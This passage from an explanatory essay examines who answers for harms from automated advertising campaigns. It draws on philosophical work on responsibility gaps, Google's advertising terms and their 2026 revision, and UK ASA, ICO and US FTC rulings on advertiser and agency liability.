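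Oimann and Tollon think that much of this debate repeats an older one about whether being responsible comes before being held responsible. Some philosophers decide whether blame is appropriate by starting with facts about the person, such as control and knowledge. Others follow P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that practices such as resentment and gratitude make people responsible. Oimann and Tollon found no writer who sides with Strawson and believes in the gap. This makes sense, because a missing capacity matters most to someone who thinks that responsibility consists in having it. Strawson's followers still have to explain when a reaction is fitting. A client's anger at the agency does not prove that the agency deserves it, just as widespread anger at toddlers would not make them responsible.

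### Many hands

A harm can also seem to be nobody's responsibility when many people contributed to it. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died. The person who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked that they were shut, and the designers had not provided lights to warn the captain. The handbook chapter uses the disaster to distinguish the problem of many hands from a true responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible. Several people were responsible for the capsizing, but it was hard to work out how much each had contributed.

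One can distinguish a gap in responsibility from missing information by imagining an investigator who has every email, contract and software log. If the investigator could say who should have acted differently, only information was missing. The retailer's $40,000 loss is clearly such a case, because the records would show that the agency proposed a target of 4 and never raised the question of incremental sales.

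Kiener rejects some writers' fear that responsibility becomes thinner as more people share it, citing the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is not a pie whose slices shrink when more people come to the table. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds the car up. Dan has fitted the car with fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car crashes, which neither choice alone would have caused. Kiener thinks both must answer for the whole crash, although one may have a stronger duty to explain than the other, so the problem is an abundance of responsible people.

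That is a good answer when an agency and a platform blame each other, but it is less helpful to a client deciding whom to call first. The client could receive five sincere, true explanations and still find nobody who accepts the job of preventing the next false headline.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996 how computing makes such situations worse. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine involved in deaths and injuries at several hospitals. Many hands is the first of her four barriers to accountability. The second is the habit of treating "bugs" as unavoidable in software, so that nobody has to explain a particular one. The third is using the computer as a scapegoat, and the fourth is ownership without liability, in which companies keep the benefits of owning software but refuse responsibility for what it does. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*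 (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies her account to machine learning.

All four of Nissenbaum's barriers could appear in the retailer's case. The agency might say that the algorithm wrote the headline, and the platform might reply that generated text is sometimes wrong and that it had disclosed this in its terms. None of this would show that nobody was responsible, because the barriers are mostly things that people and companies do and could do differently. Matthias seems to have moved some way towards this view, treating the gap more as a problem of power than of unpredictable machines. By 2023, according to The Irish Times, he thought closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

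### Four gaps, and whether the retailer has them

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think people use the term "responsibility gap" for four different gaps, only some of which depend on machines that learn.

A culpability gap exists when a harm occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The retailer's original story has no such gap, because the agency was careless about both the target and the generated text. The careful version at the start of this section may have one for the headline, but someone would still have to show that the precautions were good enough for a product that writes public claims, and a daily review might not be.

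A moral accountability gap arises when people lose the ability to explain their actions to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot tell a patient why a diagnostic system reached its conclusion. The retailer has part of this problem. The account manager can explain why the agency chose the target, but probably not why the software spent so much on one group of buyers or changed "recycled cotton" to "100% recycled cotton". The platform may know more but have commercial reasons not to share it. The gap covers the details of how the software ran the campaign, but not the agency's recommendation, because the agency had its own reasons for making it.

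Public accountability concerns the duty of officials to explain themselves to the public, so it does not apply to a clothing retailer. It would apply to a health department that used the same software to advertise vaccinations. If the software stopped showing the adverts in neighbourhoods where each response cost more, residents could reasonably ask who had decided that. The department might be unable to say, and the platform is not accountable to voters.

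The last gap concerns active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. People may not know they have this duty, or they may know but lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. The retailer's case has both problems, since the retailer did not know about the setting and the account manager may have had too many accounts to check every text.

This is the most serious of the four gaps for the retailer. It is very different from the gap Matthias described, because somebody is usually to blame for it. Here, much of the blame may belong to whoever set the account manager's workload.

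### Gaps that people might accept or welcome

Even a real culpability gap might be tolerable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's observation that bridges sometimes collapse although everybody took reasonable precautions. Societies accept this if builders have reduced the risk as far as they can and have not placed too much of it on any one person. Simpson and Müller think the same can be true of AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have settled standards for bridges, but that people dispute whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI. The reply also applies to text generators, because nobody can say that an agency met the accepted error rate for generated headlines if no such rate exists.

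Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and a person must leave one unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who both need it faces such a choice. People can pretend there is no conflict, face it and live with the guilt, or pass the decision to someone else. Passing it on moves the burden to that person, and Danaher mentions the people who review disturbing material for Facebook so that others do not have to see it. A machine can take over the choice without suffering, but people benefit fully only if they stop looking for someone to hold responsible afterwards.

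Commercial advice rarely involves a conflict of duties like that of the doctor who needs two ventilators and has one. Choosing between a target return of 4 and one of 6.7 is difficult because the share of incremental sales is uncertain. Better evidence would make that choice easier, but it would not resolve the doctor's conflict. The headline involved no conflict, because nobody had a duty to call the shirt 100% recycled.

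Tragic choices may be exceptions. A charity might have to divide its advertising between appeals for homeless people nearby and sick children abroad. A platform delivering a job advert may be unable to satisfy every reasonable idea of fairness at once, a problem Danaher describes in software for predicting reoffending. But Danaher would allow delegation only to a reliable system that takes account of the moral conflict, and only after open discussion of whether the choice is really tragic. Software designed to maximise conversion value does not take account of that conflict, and accepting a default setting hardly counts as open discussion.

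Danaher also considers the risk of agency laundering, which means hiding one's own part in a decision by passing it through a machine. For example, Facebook's software generated categories that let advertisers target anti-Semitic audiences. Facebook promised to change its practices but, according to the critics Danaher discusses, pointed to the complexity of its system and denied responsibility for what had already happened. Yet Facebook controlled the system and earned money from the adverts. Danaher replies that laundering does no harm where nobody ought to bear responsibility in the first place. This reply applies to the doctor with one ventilator, but not to a company whose difficult choice was about saving the cost of human review.

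### When the adviser knew

Matthias's premises look weakest when applied to a paid adviser who knew that the system was unpredictable. The adviser could not control each headline or bid, but could decide whether to recommend the campaign, which settings to use and what to tell the client. The adviser could also foresee the kinds of failure already familiar in the trade. The third premise, that the software is not a moral agent, still holds, but it does not excuse the adviser. If anything, knowing that the software could never be held responsible to the client was another reason for care.

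Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote about the lifts. He writes that the maker may not be responsible for the executive's missed meeting, but might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. Matthias treats this as a side issue, but it is almost the whole issue for an agency, because clients pay it to recommend the system and explain its risks.

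Responsibility also depends on what each party knew or could have foreseen. If the account manager was too new to foresee the headline, responsibility moves to the agency, which put a beginner in charge. If the platform withheld its error rates, the agency's responsibility depends largely on whether it asked for them. If it did, and told the client that it had asked and received no answer, it may deserve no blame for a failure that nobody outside the platform could have expected. It would still have to explain why it recommended a system whose error rate it did not know.

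## What the platform's contract makes the client and agency carry

Someone, probably the agency, had to accept Google's advertising terms before the retailer's campaign could run. Google calls whoever accepts them the Customer. The terms set out what the Customer and Google owe each other when a campaign goes wrong, and Google owes very little.

The wording depends on the country and the date. Google LLC, the American company, issued a version under California law on November 1, 2021. It is close to the terms that US accounts had until mid-2026 but probably not identical. *Google Seeks to Change the Rules as Advertisers File Arbitration Demands* (2026), by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, quotes a clause from those terms that the 2021 version lacks. Google's Australian subsidiary issued its own version in November 2023. New terms took effect for all accounts on July 1, 2026.

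### Answering for what the software makes

Under the 2021 terms, the Customer is "solely responsible" for its adverts, its targeting, the pages the adverts lead to and whatever those pages sell. Google offers features that choose or generate adverts, targets and pages, and calls them optional. A Customer that uses them is solely responsible for the results. As between the retailer and Google, the retailer is therefore responsible for the claim "100% recycled cotton", even though Google's software wrote it and nobody at the retailer read it.

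There is a reasonable case for this rule, since the retailer knows what its shirts contain and Google cannot check the fabric of every garment it advertises. But the retailer's page was accurate, and the error came from a text generator that only Google can fix. Holding the retailer solely responsible gives Google less reason to fix it, though Google still has some, because advertisers who keep finding false headlines may turn the feature off.

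Under the 2021 terms, Google provides the service "as is" and "with all faults", guarantees no results, and does not promise to tell the Customer about defects or errors. An agency that asks how often the generator exaggerates has no contractual right to an answer. Under its self-serve advertising terms as they stood in 2025, Meta similarly did not guarantee how many people an advert would reach or how well it would perform.

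The Customer also agrees to take part in experiments. Google added provisions about testing in September 2017, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google AdWords Terms & Conditions* (2017). In the 2021 version, the tests may affect formatting, targets, landing pages, ranking, prices and bids, and Google owes the Customer neither notice nor compensation. A client's poor results in a given month could therefore be partly due to a test that neither the client nor its agency knew about. Google says the test results must be timely and valid. That is a fair argument against giving notice, but it does not explain why Google could not compensate the Customer afterwards.

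### Damages, credits and the indemnity

The 2021 terms limit both sides to direct damages, roughly the losses that follow immediately from a breach. The Australian terms also exclude lost profit by name. Under the 2021 wording, a client could still argue that its lost profit was a direct loss, though Google would surely dispute it.

The contract also caps what either side can owe the other at the amount payable to Google in the thirty days before the activity that first gave rise to the claim. The cap applies to both sides, but every exception to it concerns something the Customer owes. It does not cover the Customer's advertising bills or certain breaches by the Customer, such as distributing malware, disclosing a confidential test feature or speaking publicly about its relationship with Google without permission.

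The most important exception is the indemnity, which is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. If a third party brings a claim over the adverts, the targeting, the landing pages or the products, the Customer must defend Google and pay its costs, including legal fees, without limit. The Australian terms excuse the Customer to the extent that the claim results directly from Google's negligence, misconduct or breach, but the 2021 terms do not.

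Under the 2021 terms, the Customer waives any claim about a charge unless it complains within 60 days of the invoice date. For fraudulent clicks, or adverts that Google failed to deliver to the selected targets, the only remedy is advertising credit, which Google issues at its "reasonable discretion" and the Customer must spend within another 60 days.

### When the agency accepts for the client

An agency that accepts these terms warrants that it has authority to act for its client and has bound the client to them. If it has not bound the client, the agency must itself perform any obligation the client would have had. Both the 2021 and the Australian versions contain this clause.

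Suppose the agency opened the retailer's account in its own name, and its contract with the retailer never mentioned Google's terms. If a customer who bought the shirt sues Google over the headline, Google can demand the indemnity from the agency, even though the agency did not sell the shirt and earns only a fee from the campaign. Whether the agency can recover the money from the retailer depends on their contract with each other.

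Binding the client to the terms does not clearly free the agency from responsibility. The terms then apply to both, but the agency is still the Customer. Meta's 2025 terms were more explicit. They required an agency to have authority to bind the advertiser, and they allowed Meta to hold the agency responsible if the advertiser broke the rules.

One clause does protect the client by requiring the agency to report to it, at least monthly, what the agency spent with Google and the cost, clicks and impressions (times an advert appeared). These reports make it harder for an agency to hide a markup on the advertising, but they would not have exposed the retailer's $40,000 loss because they need not include sales, let alone incremental sales.

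### What changed in July 2026

Under the older wording, the Customer was responsible for generated adverts because it had chosen to use the features that made them and could have refused. Google appears to have dropped that reasoning. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Terms of Service Updated For AI Changes After 8 Years* (2026) used Gemini, Google's own AI model, to compare the old and new US terms, and according to Gemini's output, the language about "optional" features had gone. Common Thread Collective's *Google Ads New Terms of Service* (2026), an article by an e-commerce agency, quotes a new clause authorising Google to use automated features "to format, select, or generate targets, ads, or destinations on Customer's behalf".

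Common Thread Collective points out that advertisers can still switch off final URL expansion and automatically created adverts, so the practical change may be small. The justification for holding an account manager responsible for leaving a default setting on has changed more. The contract used to at least give the agency a choice, but it now grants the authorisation first and leaves the agency to find the settings that narrow it.

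The words "on Customer's behalf" also make Google sound like the client's legal agent, someone with authority to act for the client and bind it. Legal agents normally owe loyalty to the people they act for. The 2021 terms state that they create no agency relationship, and Search Engine Roundtable's list of changes does not mention that disclaimer. If the disclaimer is still in the terms, Google has an agent's power over the campaign but has not accepted an agent's duties.

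In its notice to advertisers, Google (2026) also refers to their "continued obligation to review, approve, or remove" all automatically generated campaigns and adverts. The word "continued" is not quite accurate, because the 2021 terms contain no express duty to review and only make the Customer responsible for the result. A duty to review concerns conduct, so a client that never looks at its generated headlines could be in breach even if every headline is true.

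The duty applies to a great deal of material. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that advertisers generated nearly 70 million creative assets with Gemini in the last quarter of 2025, or about 760,000 a day. It adds that the terms make no exemption for agencies. A promise to review text doesn't mean people can do so on this scale. The word "or" in Google's notice suggests that removing a bad headline after it has run could satisfy the contract.

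Zazoun (2026), in *Google Ads' new Terms of Service*, argues that authority has moved to Google while accountability has stayed where it was. This conclusion suits Zazoun's employer, which sells independent monitoring of Google campaigns. But it may understate the change, since advertisers now have an explicit duty to check work that Google's software does.

### Agreeing by carrying on, and complaining in private

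Google told advertisers that the new terms would apply without any action on their part. Courts have accepted this way of changing a contract before. *Court Upholds Google's Ad TOS Amendment to Add an Arbitration Clause* (2025), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, discusses one such decision. Google had announced its 2017 arbitration clause by email, in a blog post and in a login alert, and the court sent two advertisers' claims to arbitration. The post on Goldman's blog singles out the login alert. According to Common Thread Collective, advertisers saw no login prompt in 2026. This may give them a slightly better argument that they never agreed to the new terms.

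Arbitration replaces a public court with private decision-makers. In *Trudeau v. Google LLC* (2018), advertisers accused Google of misrepresenting its advertising programme, and a federal court in California sent their claims to arbitration. Under Google's 2021 terms, three arbitrators hear the case in Santa Clara County, California, and the parties must keep even its existence confidential unless the law requires otherwise. The arbitrators can order relief only for the individual claimant.

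This is still a forum in Bovens's sense, since Google has to answer the claim and may have to pay. But other advertisers learn nothing from the answer. If the text generator regularly added "100%" to claims about fabric, each retailer would have to discover and prove this separately.

The 2026 terms make it somewhat easier to bring small disputes in the United States. Search Engine Roundtable lists arbitration in the advertiser's own county, access to small claims courts and a 30-day window for opting out of arbitration. The terms also provide for "batch arbitration", in which one arbitrator can decide up to 100 similar claims together when coordinated claimants file 25 or more. Boies Schiller Flexner, writing for advertisers who may want to sue Google, objects that this deprives them of individual decisions. That could matter a lot in a large antitrust claim, but a retailer with a $5,000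 complaint might be glad to share an arbitrator, especially since the terms generally make each side pay its own lawyers.

### What the retailer could recover

Google most likely owes nothing for the $40,000 campaign loss. It pursued the target return of 4 and achieved it. It had not guaranteed results or promised to warn the retailer that half the buyers would have bought anyway. Without a breach, there are no damages for the cap to limit.

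A billing complaint might do better. Suppose $5,000 of the retailer's spending went on fraudulent clicks, and Google's invoice is dated March 31. The retailer must complain by May 30. If Google accepts the complaint, it gives the retailer $5,000 of advertising credit. This is nearly as good as cash to a company that will keep advertising with Google anyway. But each dollar spent on the retailer's campaign earned only 60 cents of margin on incremental sales (0.30 × 0.5 × 4). If the retailer has sensibly decided to stop the campaign, spending the credit on it would earn only $3,000 of margin.

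The cap matters if the retailer can prove a breach. Suppose Google had agreed to keep text generation off for this account, the software generated text anyway, and an arbitrator held that this broke the contract. The most the retailer could recover would depend on how long it had been a customer. The table assumes it spends a steady $100,000 a month.

| When the breach begins | Cap under the 2021 terms | Cap under the Australian terms |
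|---|---|---|
| First day of a new account | $0 | A$25,000 |
| Day 16 of a new account | About $50,000 | A$25,000 |
| After three full months of advertising | About $100,000 | About $300,000 |

The zero comes from reading the 2021 clause literally, because a new customer owed Google nothing in the previous thirty days. An arbitrator might reject that reading. The Australian terms avoid the problem by allowing the greater of A$25,000 and the previous three months' charges.

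Agencies may also be able to recover less since 2026. Search Engine Roundtable reports that the US cap now counts only the advertiser account in dispute. An agency that was the Customer for thirty clients of this size could previously have argued for a cap of $3 million. In a dispute about one account, the cap would now be about $100,000.

The false headline could leave the retailer owing Google money. Suppose 2,000 people each paid $10 extra for the shirt because they believed it was entirely recycled, and they sue both the retailer and Google. The retailer refunds $20,000, while Google spends $60,000 on lawyers and wins. Under the 2021 indemnity, the retailer owes Google the $60,000, so the headline costs it $80,000, twice the loss on the campaign, before it has paid its own lawyers.

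Under the Australian terms, the retailer could argue that the claim resulted directly from Google's negligence. It would have to show that Google had been careless in building or testing the generator, and one wrong headline would probably not be enough. Evidence that Google knew about a pattern of such errors would be much stronger, but Google is most likely to hold that evidence.

### A feature the agency had refused

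The contract can also leave an agency paying for something it advised against. In Search Engine Land's *Google, Meta, and the long history of misaligned incentives in paid media*, Jay Stampfl, founder of the agency Blackbird PPC, describes a dispute from about six years earlier. Google representatives had proposed a product with broader targeting and more aggressive bidding. The agency refused it, but Stampfl says the representatives switched it on anyway. The campaigns spent significantly more without producing additional conversions.

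The agency compensated its client and tried to recover the money from Google, which replied that the agency had set the budgets and that Google was entitled to spend up to them. Stampfl pursued the matter for weeks without success.

This is one party's account, and the article gives no amounts and no comment from Google. Stampfl's business also depends on clients not handing everything to the platform. Google's reported answer is still believable because treating a budget as permission to spend is consistent with the logic of the contract. Stampfl's agency had set its budgets as ceilings that it never meant to reach. A budget strictly limits how much the software can spend, but it doesn't specify what the client wanted to buy.

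If the terms at the time resembled the 2021 version, the agency had a good argument, because the Customer did not have to authorise optional features and this customer had refused. Google might have relied on its right to run tests, although switching on a product after a customer has declined it looks more like selling than testing. The agency's argument would be harder to make today because the terms no longer include the word "optional".

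Stampfl writes that the agency had to compensate the client, but doesn't say whether their contract required it or the agency wanted to keep the client's business. Either way, if Stampfl is right, the agency paid for a choice that Google's employees made against the agency's advice.

### What a contract can and cannot settle

A contract can settle who pays whom only among the companies that accept it. The people who bought the shirt never accepted Google's terms, so the words "solely responsible" do not take away any claim they have against Google. If Google pays such a claim, the indemnity moves the cost back to the retailer or the agency. A consumer regulator is not a party to the contract either, and a private agreement does not release the retailer from a public duty.

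The contract does even less to shift blame. The indemnity makes a small retailer the insurer of a very large company, and an insurer pays for a loss without taking on the blame for it. If Google knew that its generator often made such errors, it would still bear its share of the blame, even if the retailer paid the full amount.

Contracts have some moral weight. They can create role responsibility. An agency that promised to review generated adverts but never opens the list has broken that promise. Accepting a risk also weakens a later complaint about it. A retailer that read the terms, understood that Google guaranteed nothing and went ahead cannot fairly say that Google deceived it about results.

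The weight that acceptance deserves depends on how much choice the advertiser had. Small advertisers cannot negotiate Google's terms, Google can change them by notice, and the retailer in the example may never have seen them. The agency has less excuse for not knowing the terms, because it works with them every day. When it recommends an automated campaign, it is also recommending that the client accept the uncapped indemnity, the 60-day deadline and the duty to review, so its advice is incomplete if it tells the client only about the target return.

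## When the advertiser answers for an advert that software made or placed

Regardless of Google's terms, a retailer that trades in Britain may have to answer to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) for a false headline. The ASA is a self-regulatory body that the advertising industry set up and funds. It applies the CAP Code, the industry's rulebook for adverts outside television and radio. It investigates complaints from the public and uses AI to search for adverts that may break the rules. When it finds a breach, it usually orders the advertiser not to show the advert again in the same form and tells it what to change in future. It then publishes the ruling, including the advertiser's name and defence.

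The ASA is a forum in Bovens's sense. The rulings discussed here involved no fines or compensation, so they concern accountability more than liability.

The CAP Code has no special rules for AI. According to the ASA's *Disclosure of AI in Advertising*, the existing rules apply however an advertiser generates, edits or targets its content. Lewis Silkin's *New guidance for AI generated ads* (2023) reported that, as of August 2023, the ASA knew of no ruling it had made on an advert created with AI. But it had ruled earlier that year on an advert from a Performance Max campaign.

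### A photograph in an automated campaign

The clothing company Stripe & Stare advertised a pyjama set on the gaming website IGN in December 2022 with a photograph of a young woman in an unbuttoned top. A complainant objected that the picture sexualised her and she seemed to be under 18. The company told the ASA that its digital marketing agency had run the advert through Performance Max, "who had selected this image for use". It added that the picture had run for a year without other complaints and that the model was 27.

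The ASA rejected the complaint about the model's age but decided that the advert objectified her. It answered the Performance Max defence in two sentences, saying that the advertiser would have provided the image for its campaign and that, "regardless", advertisers were primarily responsible for making sure their adverts complied with the Code.

The first sentence would have been enough to decide the case, since a company that gives software a photograph can expect the software to use it. The second goes much further, and the ASA has relied on it since. The ASA's *Generative AI & Advertising* cites the ruling as showing that advertisers keep primary responsibility at every stage, even when software generates or distributes the whole campaign. The ASA's *AI and Deepfakes* adds that the advert was irresponsible partly because placing it on a gaming website was poor targeting. But the ruling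 did not criticise the targeting. It mentioned the website when explaining how prominent the image was. The difference matters because Performance Max chooses the placements.

It is also unclear who picked the photograph, because Stripe & Stare's "who" could refer to the agency or to the software. Lewis Silkin (2025) writes that Performance Max chose it from the inner pages of the company's website, but this is not in the published ruling. Google could not help because it could not find the advert. Although the advert broke the Code, Google said the image complied with its own policy on sexual content, provided that it was shown only to users whom Google could identify as adults and who had not turned on SafeSearch.

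The ASA addressed its order only to Stripe & Stare, not to the agency or Google, although the word "primarily" allows for others to share responsibility.

### Words that the advertiser says it did not intend

In December 2024 a Google search advert for Phlo Clinic, an online health service, contained the words "Weight loss Injections". All injectable weight-loss drugs in the UK are prescription-only, and the CAP Code forbids advertising such medicines to the public. Phlo told the ASA that the phrase had appeared inadvertently, and that it had used Dynamic Search Ads, an automated Google format, which had generated the text from the user's search term.

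Google, however, said the format takes its headlines from the advertiser's own website, and that advertisers choose whether to use it. Phlo said the advert came down before the investigation began, while Google said it came down after Google learned of the investigation. The ASA did not resolve either disagreement. It asked the medicines regulator for advice, decided that consumers would take the phrase to mean prescription drugs, and ruled against Phlo.

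Lewis Silkin says that the ASA "again emphasised" in this case that automated formats are no excuse, but the published assessment does not discuss automation. The outcome still supports the firm's advice, because Phlo offered automation as its explanation and the ASA still ruled against it. But Phlo had chosen the format, and the ruling gives no reasons that would help with a harder case, such as one where an advertiser had switched text generation off and the platform generated text anyway.

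A June 2025 Google advert for the clothing company Superdry offered "a wardrobe that combines style and sustainability". Superdry told the ASA (2025) that this was a Performance Max advert, so a person's search determined which page of its website they reached. It said that where a product had environmental credentials, its page explained them. Superdry did not suggest that software had written the claim, and it acknowledged that it had produced the advert in error.

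The ASA decided that people would understand "sustainable" to mean that Superdry's products did no environmental harm over their whole life cycle. Superdry could show that 64% of the garments, footwear and accessories it had bought contained sustainably sourced material, which is a much weaker claim. The advert did not explain what "sustainable" meant. The ASA's assessment again left out automation, but the ruling matters in practice for automated campaigns. If the software decides which page each person lands on, the advertiser cannot count on a particular page to explain a claim that the advert does not.

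On the same day, the ASA ruled against Nike and Lacoste for similar claims. Lewis Silkin's account of those two cases mentions no automated campaign, yet the ASA gave both companies much the same instruction as Superdry. Using Performance Max does not seem to have helped or hurt Superdry's position.

The retailer's "100% recycled cotton" claim would be an easier case than any of these. The ASA would ask for evidence that the shirt was entirely recycled, and the retailer would have none. Explaining that software had changed an accurate sentence on its website might make readers of the ruling more sympathetic to the retailer, but it would probably not change the result.

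### The seller who had never seen the advert

Together, these rulings suggest that the company that benefits from an advert is responsible for it, whoever composed it, though the ASA has not put the principle in those words. A case about nicotine vapes is a better test than the clothing cases because the seller had almost no control.

The ASA's ruling in *Golden Vape UK Ltd* (2025) concerned a paid Google listing for replacement vape pods. The CAP Code bans such adverts for unlicensed nicotine products. Golden Vape said it had never run an advert on Google or anywhere else. It had listed the pods on eBay, and a website called Shoparade.uk had advertised the listing. eBay's user agreement required sellers to let third parties advertise their goods. Sellers could not opt out and were not told when their goods were advertised. eBay paid the third party a fee if a customer bought through the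 advert.

The ASA accepted that Shoparade had created the advert alone and without Golden Vape's knowledge, but still held Golden Vape responsible "as the marketer". It reached the same conclusion about another eBay seller in a companion case, *UK Electronic Cigarette Ltd* (2025), even though a third party might have created that advert without the seller's input.

Benefit alone cannot explain this result, because Golden Vape was not the only company that stood to gain from a sale. Shoparade would earn a fee, and eBay and the manufacturer of the pods would presumably gain too. The ASA gave instructions to Golden Vape and Shoparade but not to eBay, whose user agreement had made the advert possible. A more exact version of the principle is that the company selling the advertised goods must answer for the advert, and whoever placed it may have to as well.

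It is hard to see what Golden Vape should have done beforehand. It could have left eBay, or searched Google for adverts it had no reason to think existed. The ruling would be unfair if "responsible" meant "to blame". It makes more sense as an order about future adverts, because Golden Vape now knew about the clause in eBay's agreement and could decide whether to keep selling there. But the ASA did not explain how a seller could stay on eBay while keeping its vapes out of Google adverts.

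Golden Vape lost again in February 2026, over wording such as "Limited Time Offer" and "Buy 6 Get 6 Free". According to Tobacco Control Laws' *ASA Adjudication on Golden Vape UK Ltd* (2026), the company argued that eight adverts contained only factual information, which the Code allows in places under the seller's control. The ASA considered them promotional and ordered that they must not appear again. It had made almost the same order over the advert that Golden Vape had never seen. This uniform remedy is easy to apply, but it does not distinguish a seller who chose the words from one who knew nothing about them.

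*ASA rules against brand for an ad it had never seen* (2025), by the law firm RPC, draws a broad lesson from the first case. It advises that businesses must monitor all promotional material linked to their products, including adverts by resellers, and that a lack of oversight is no defence. This may be prudent, but the ASA did not announce a general duty to monitor, and the case concerned a seller's own listing. RPC also describes the advert as auto-generated, while the ASA said only that Shoparade had created it. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about software in particular, though it strongly suggests that lack of control does not excuse an advertiser. If Golden Vape was held responsible despite having no involvement at all, a client that agreed to an automated campaign has little chance of escaping responsibility on the ground that it did not choose each advert.

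### AI agents and personal data

The ASA judges the content of adverts, while the Information Commission's Office (ICO) enforces the UK's data protection law, which covers how companies use personal information to decide who sees an advert. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) examines campaigns in which AI agents choose audiences or coordinate work across several advertising systems. It concludes that an organisation "can't transfer its responsibility" by having such a system run or optimise a campaign, and that the technology creates no new set of data protection requirements.

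The ICO said in January that giving AI agency does not remove human, "and therefore organisational", responsibility (quoted in Gupte, 2026, *ICO Tech Futures Report*). It made the same point again in October, saying that an agent's autonomy was no excuse for poor compliance.

Data protection law divides responsibility more finely than the ASA does. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal information, from a processor, which follows the controller's instructions. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026), the ICO looks at what each company does, whatever the contract calls it. Setting a campaign's goal does not necessarily make an advertiser responsible for every use of data. Several companies can also be joint controllers. Mondaq's *Is Anyone Really A Processor In The Age Of AI?*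 explains that joint controllers need not bear equal responsibility, and that a company can be one without access to the data.

Suppose a platform infers from a chatbot conversation that somebody has eczema, and shows them an advert for the retailer's cotton shirts. The ICO would treat the inference as sensitive health information even if it was only a guess, and would expect the person's explicit consent. If the retailer had only asked for more sales, it might have a good argument that the platform was responsible for the inference, but that argument would be very weak if the retailer had told an AI agent to look for people with skin conditions.

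Hunton reports that the ICO also expects an organisation to understand the goal it has given the system, the personal data the system can use, the actions it may take, and the points at which a person can step in. Reviewing the results after the campaign is not enough. In its October call for evidence, the ICO suggested registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). An agency that followed this advice would know which employee to ask about an agent's permissions, but it would still need the platform's help to explain what happened inside the platform.

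The ICO notes that organisations now depend more on suppliers for information. It wants organisations to obtain evidence about data sources and controls instead of relying on labels or contractual promises. A large advertiser may be able to insist on such evidence, but a small retailer probably cannot.

### When an American agency is liable too

United States law is as strict as the ASA in holding advertisers responsible for work they delegate. In *Libbey-Owens-Ford Glass Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1965), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered television commercials for car windows. A film producer had exaggerated how clear the advertiser's glass was, in one case by filming through an open window. The glass company said that it had asked its agency for a fair commercial and had not known about the trick. The court held that the company could not escape liability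 by delegating its advertising to an independent contractor.

An agency's responsibility depends more on what it did and knew. *Advertising and Marketing on the Internet*, a guide from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, considers how far the agency participated in preparing the advert and whether it knew, or should have known, that the advert was deceptive. An agency must review the evidence behind a claim and may not simply take the client's word for it.

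In the leading example, Standard Oil of California and its agency, BBD&O, broadcast a 1970 commercial for a petrol additive in which a meter fell from 100, marked "dirty", to 20, marked "clean". The meter was genuine, but its numbers were not percentages. Hydrocarbon emissions had fallen by 50% in the test, not 80%, and some pollutants had not fallen at all. The test cars had also run on specially dirty fuel.

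BBD&O argued that it was entitled to rely on several checks. Standard Oil's engineers and lawyers had approved the campaign, an independent laboratory had reviewed the tests, and the announcer, a former astronaut, had studied the technical reports. The Ninth Circuit held BBD&O liable anyway in *Standard Oil Company of California v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978). The checks had focused on whether the tests were accurate, and nobody had paid enough attention to what viewers would conclude from the dial, a problem that could be seen without engineering expertise. But the court narrowed the FTC's order, which had covered every product that either company advertised.

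The court said that the more an agency participates, the more care it must take. It counted writing the text, creating the pictures, researching public attitudes and choosing the audience as participation. This test is harder to apply to automated campaigns, because software now does much of that work. An agency could argue that it participated less, and so owed less care, because it left the writing and targeting to software.

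That argument should probably fail when the agency set up the campaign and left text generation on, since the FTC also counts taking part in an advert's distribution. The question of knowledge is harder. An agency may know that one generated headline in 200 is false without knowing which one. If the agency could have read the false headline before it ran, its position resembles that of BBD&O, which missed something in plain view. If the software published the headline before anybody could read it, the FTC would need to argue that the agency should have known enough not to use the feature. None of these older cases involved generated text, so the answer is uncertain.

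A 2018 settlement gives some idea of how much checking might be enough. The FTC and the state of Maine had accused the agency Marketing Architects of helping to sell weight-loss products with unsupported claims, and the agency settled for $2 million without admitting or denying the allegations. According to *FTC Issues a $2 Million Reminder to Ad Agencies*, published by the 4A's, the American agencies' trade body, the FTC said the agency knew better partly because of an earlier FTC case against another of its clients over similar claims. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2018), the agency has a defence for some future claims if it makes a reasonable inquiry and neither knows nor has reason to know of the problem. The order binds only Marketing Architects, but by analogy, an agency that has already seen a text generator exaggerate for one client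 would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to expect the same for the next.

The FTC does not seem to use this power often. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Targets Car Maker–and its Advertising Agency–for Deceptive Demonstration* called a case against Nissan's agency unusual. The FTC can also pursue individuals, and in another case it held the owner of a marketing agency personally liable. The general test, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC issues order banning marketing agency from working in the auto industry*, is whether the person took part directly or had authority to control what happened. An agency owner who never opens the advertising account could still have that authority.

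### Is it fair to put the duty on the advertiser?

The strongest practical argument for holding advertisers strictly responsible is that it gives the ASA one clear company to address, so it can deal with an advert without resolving disputes about what caused the problem. Google could not find the Stripe & Stare advert, and Phlo and Google disagreed about where the headline came from. If the advertiser's duty had depended on whether a person or a program made the choice, the ASA would have needed evidence that the companies could not supply or agree on.

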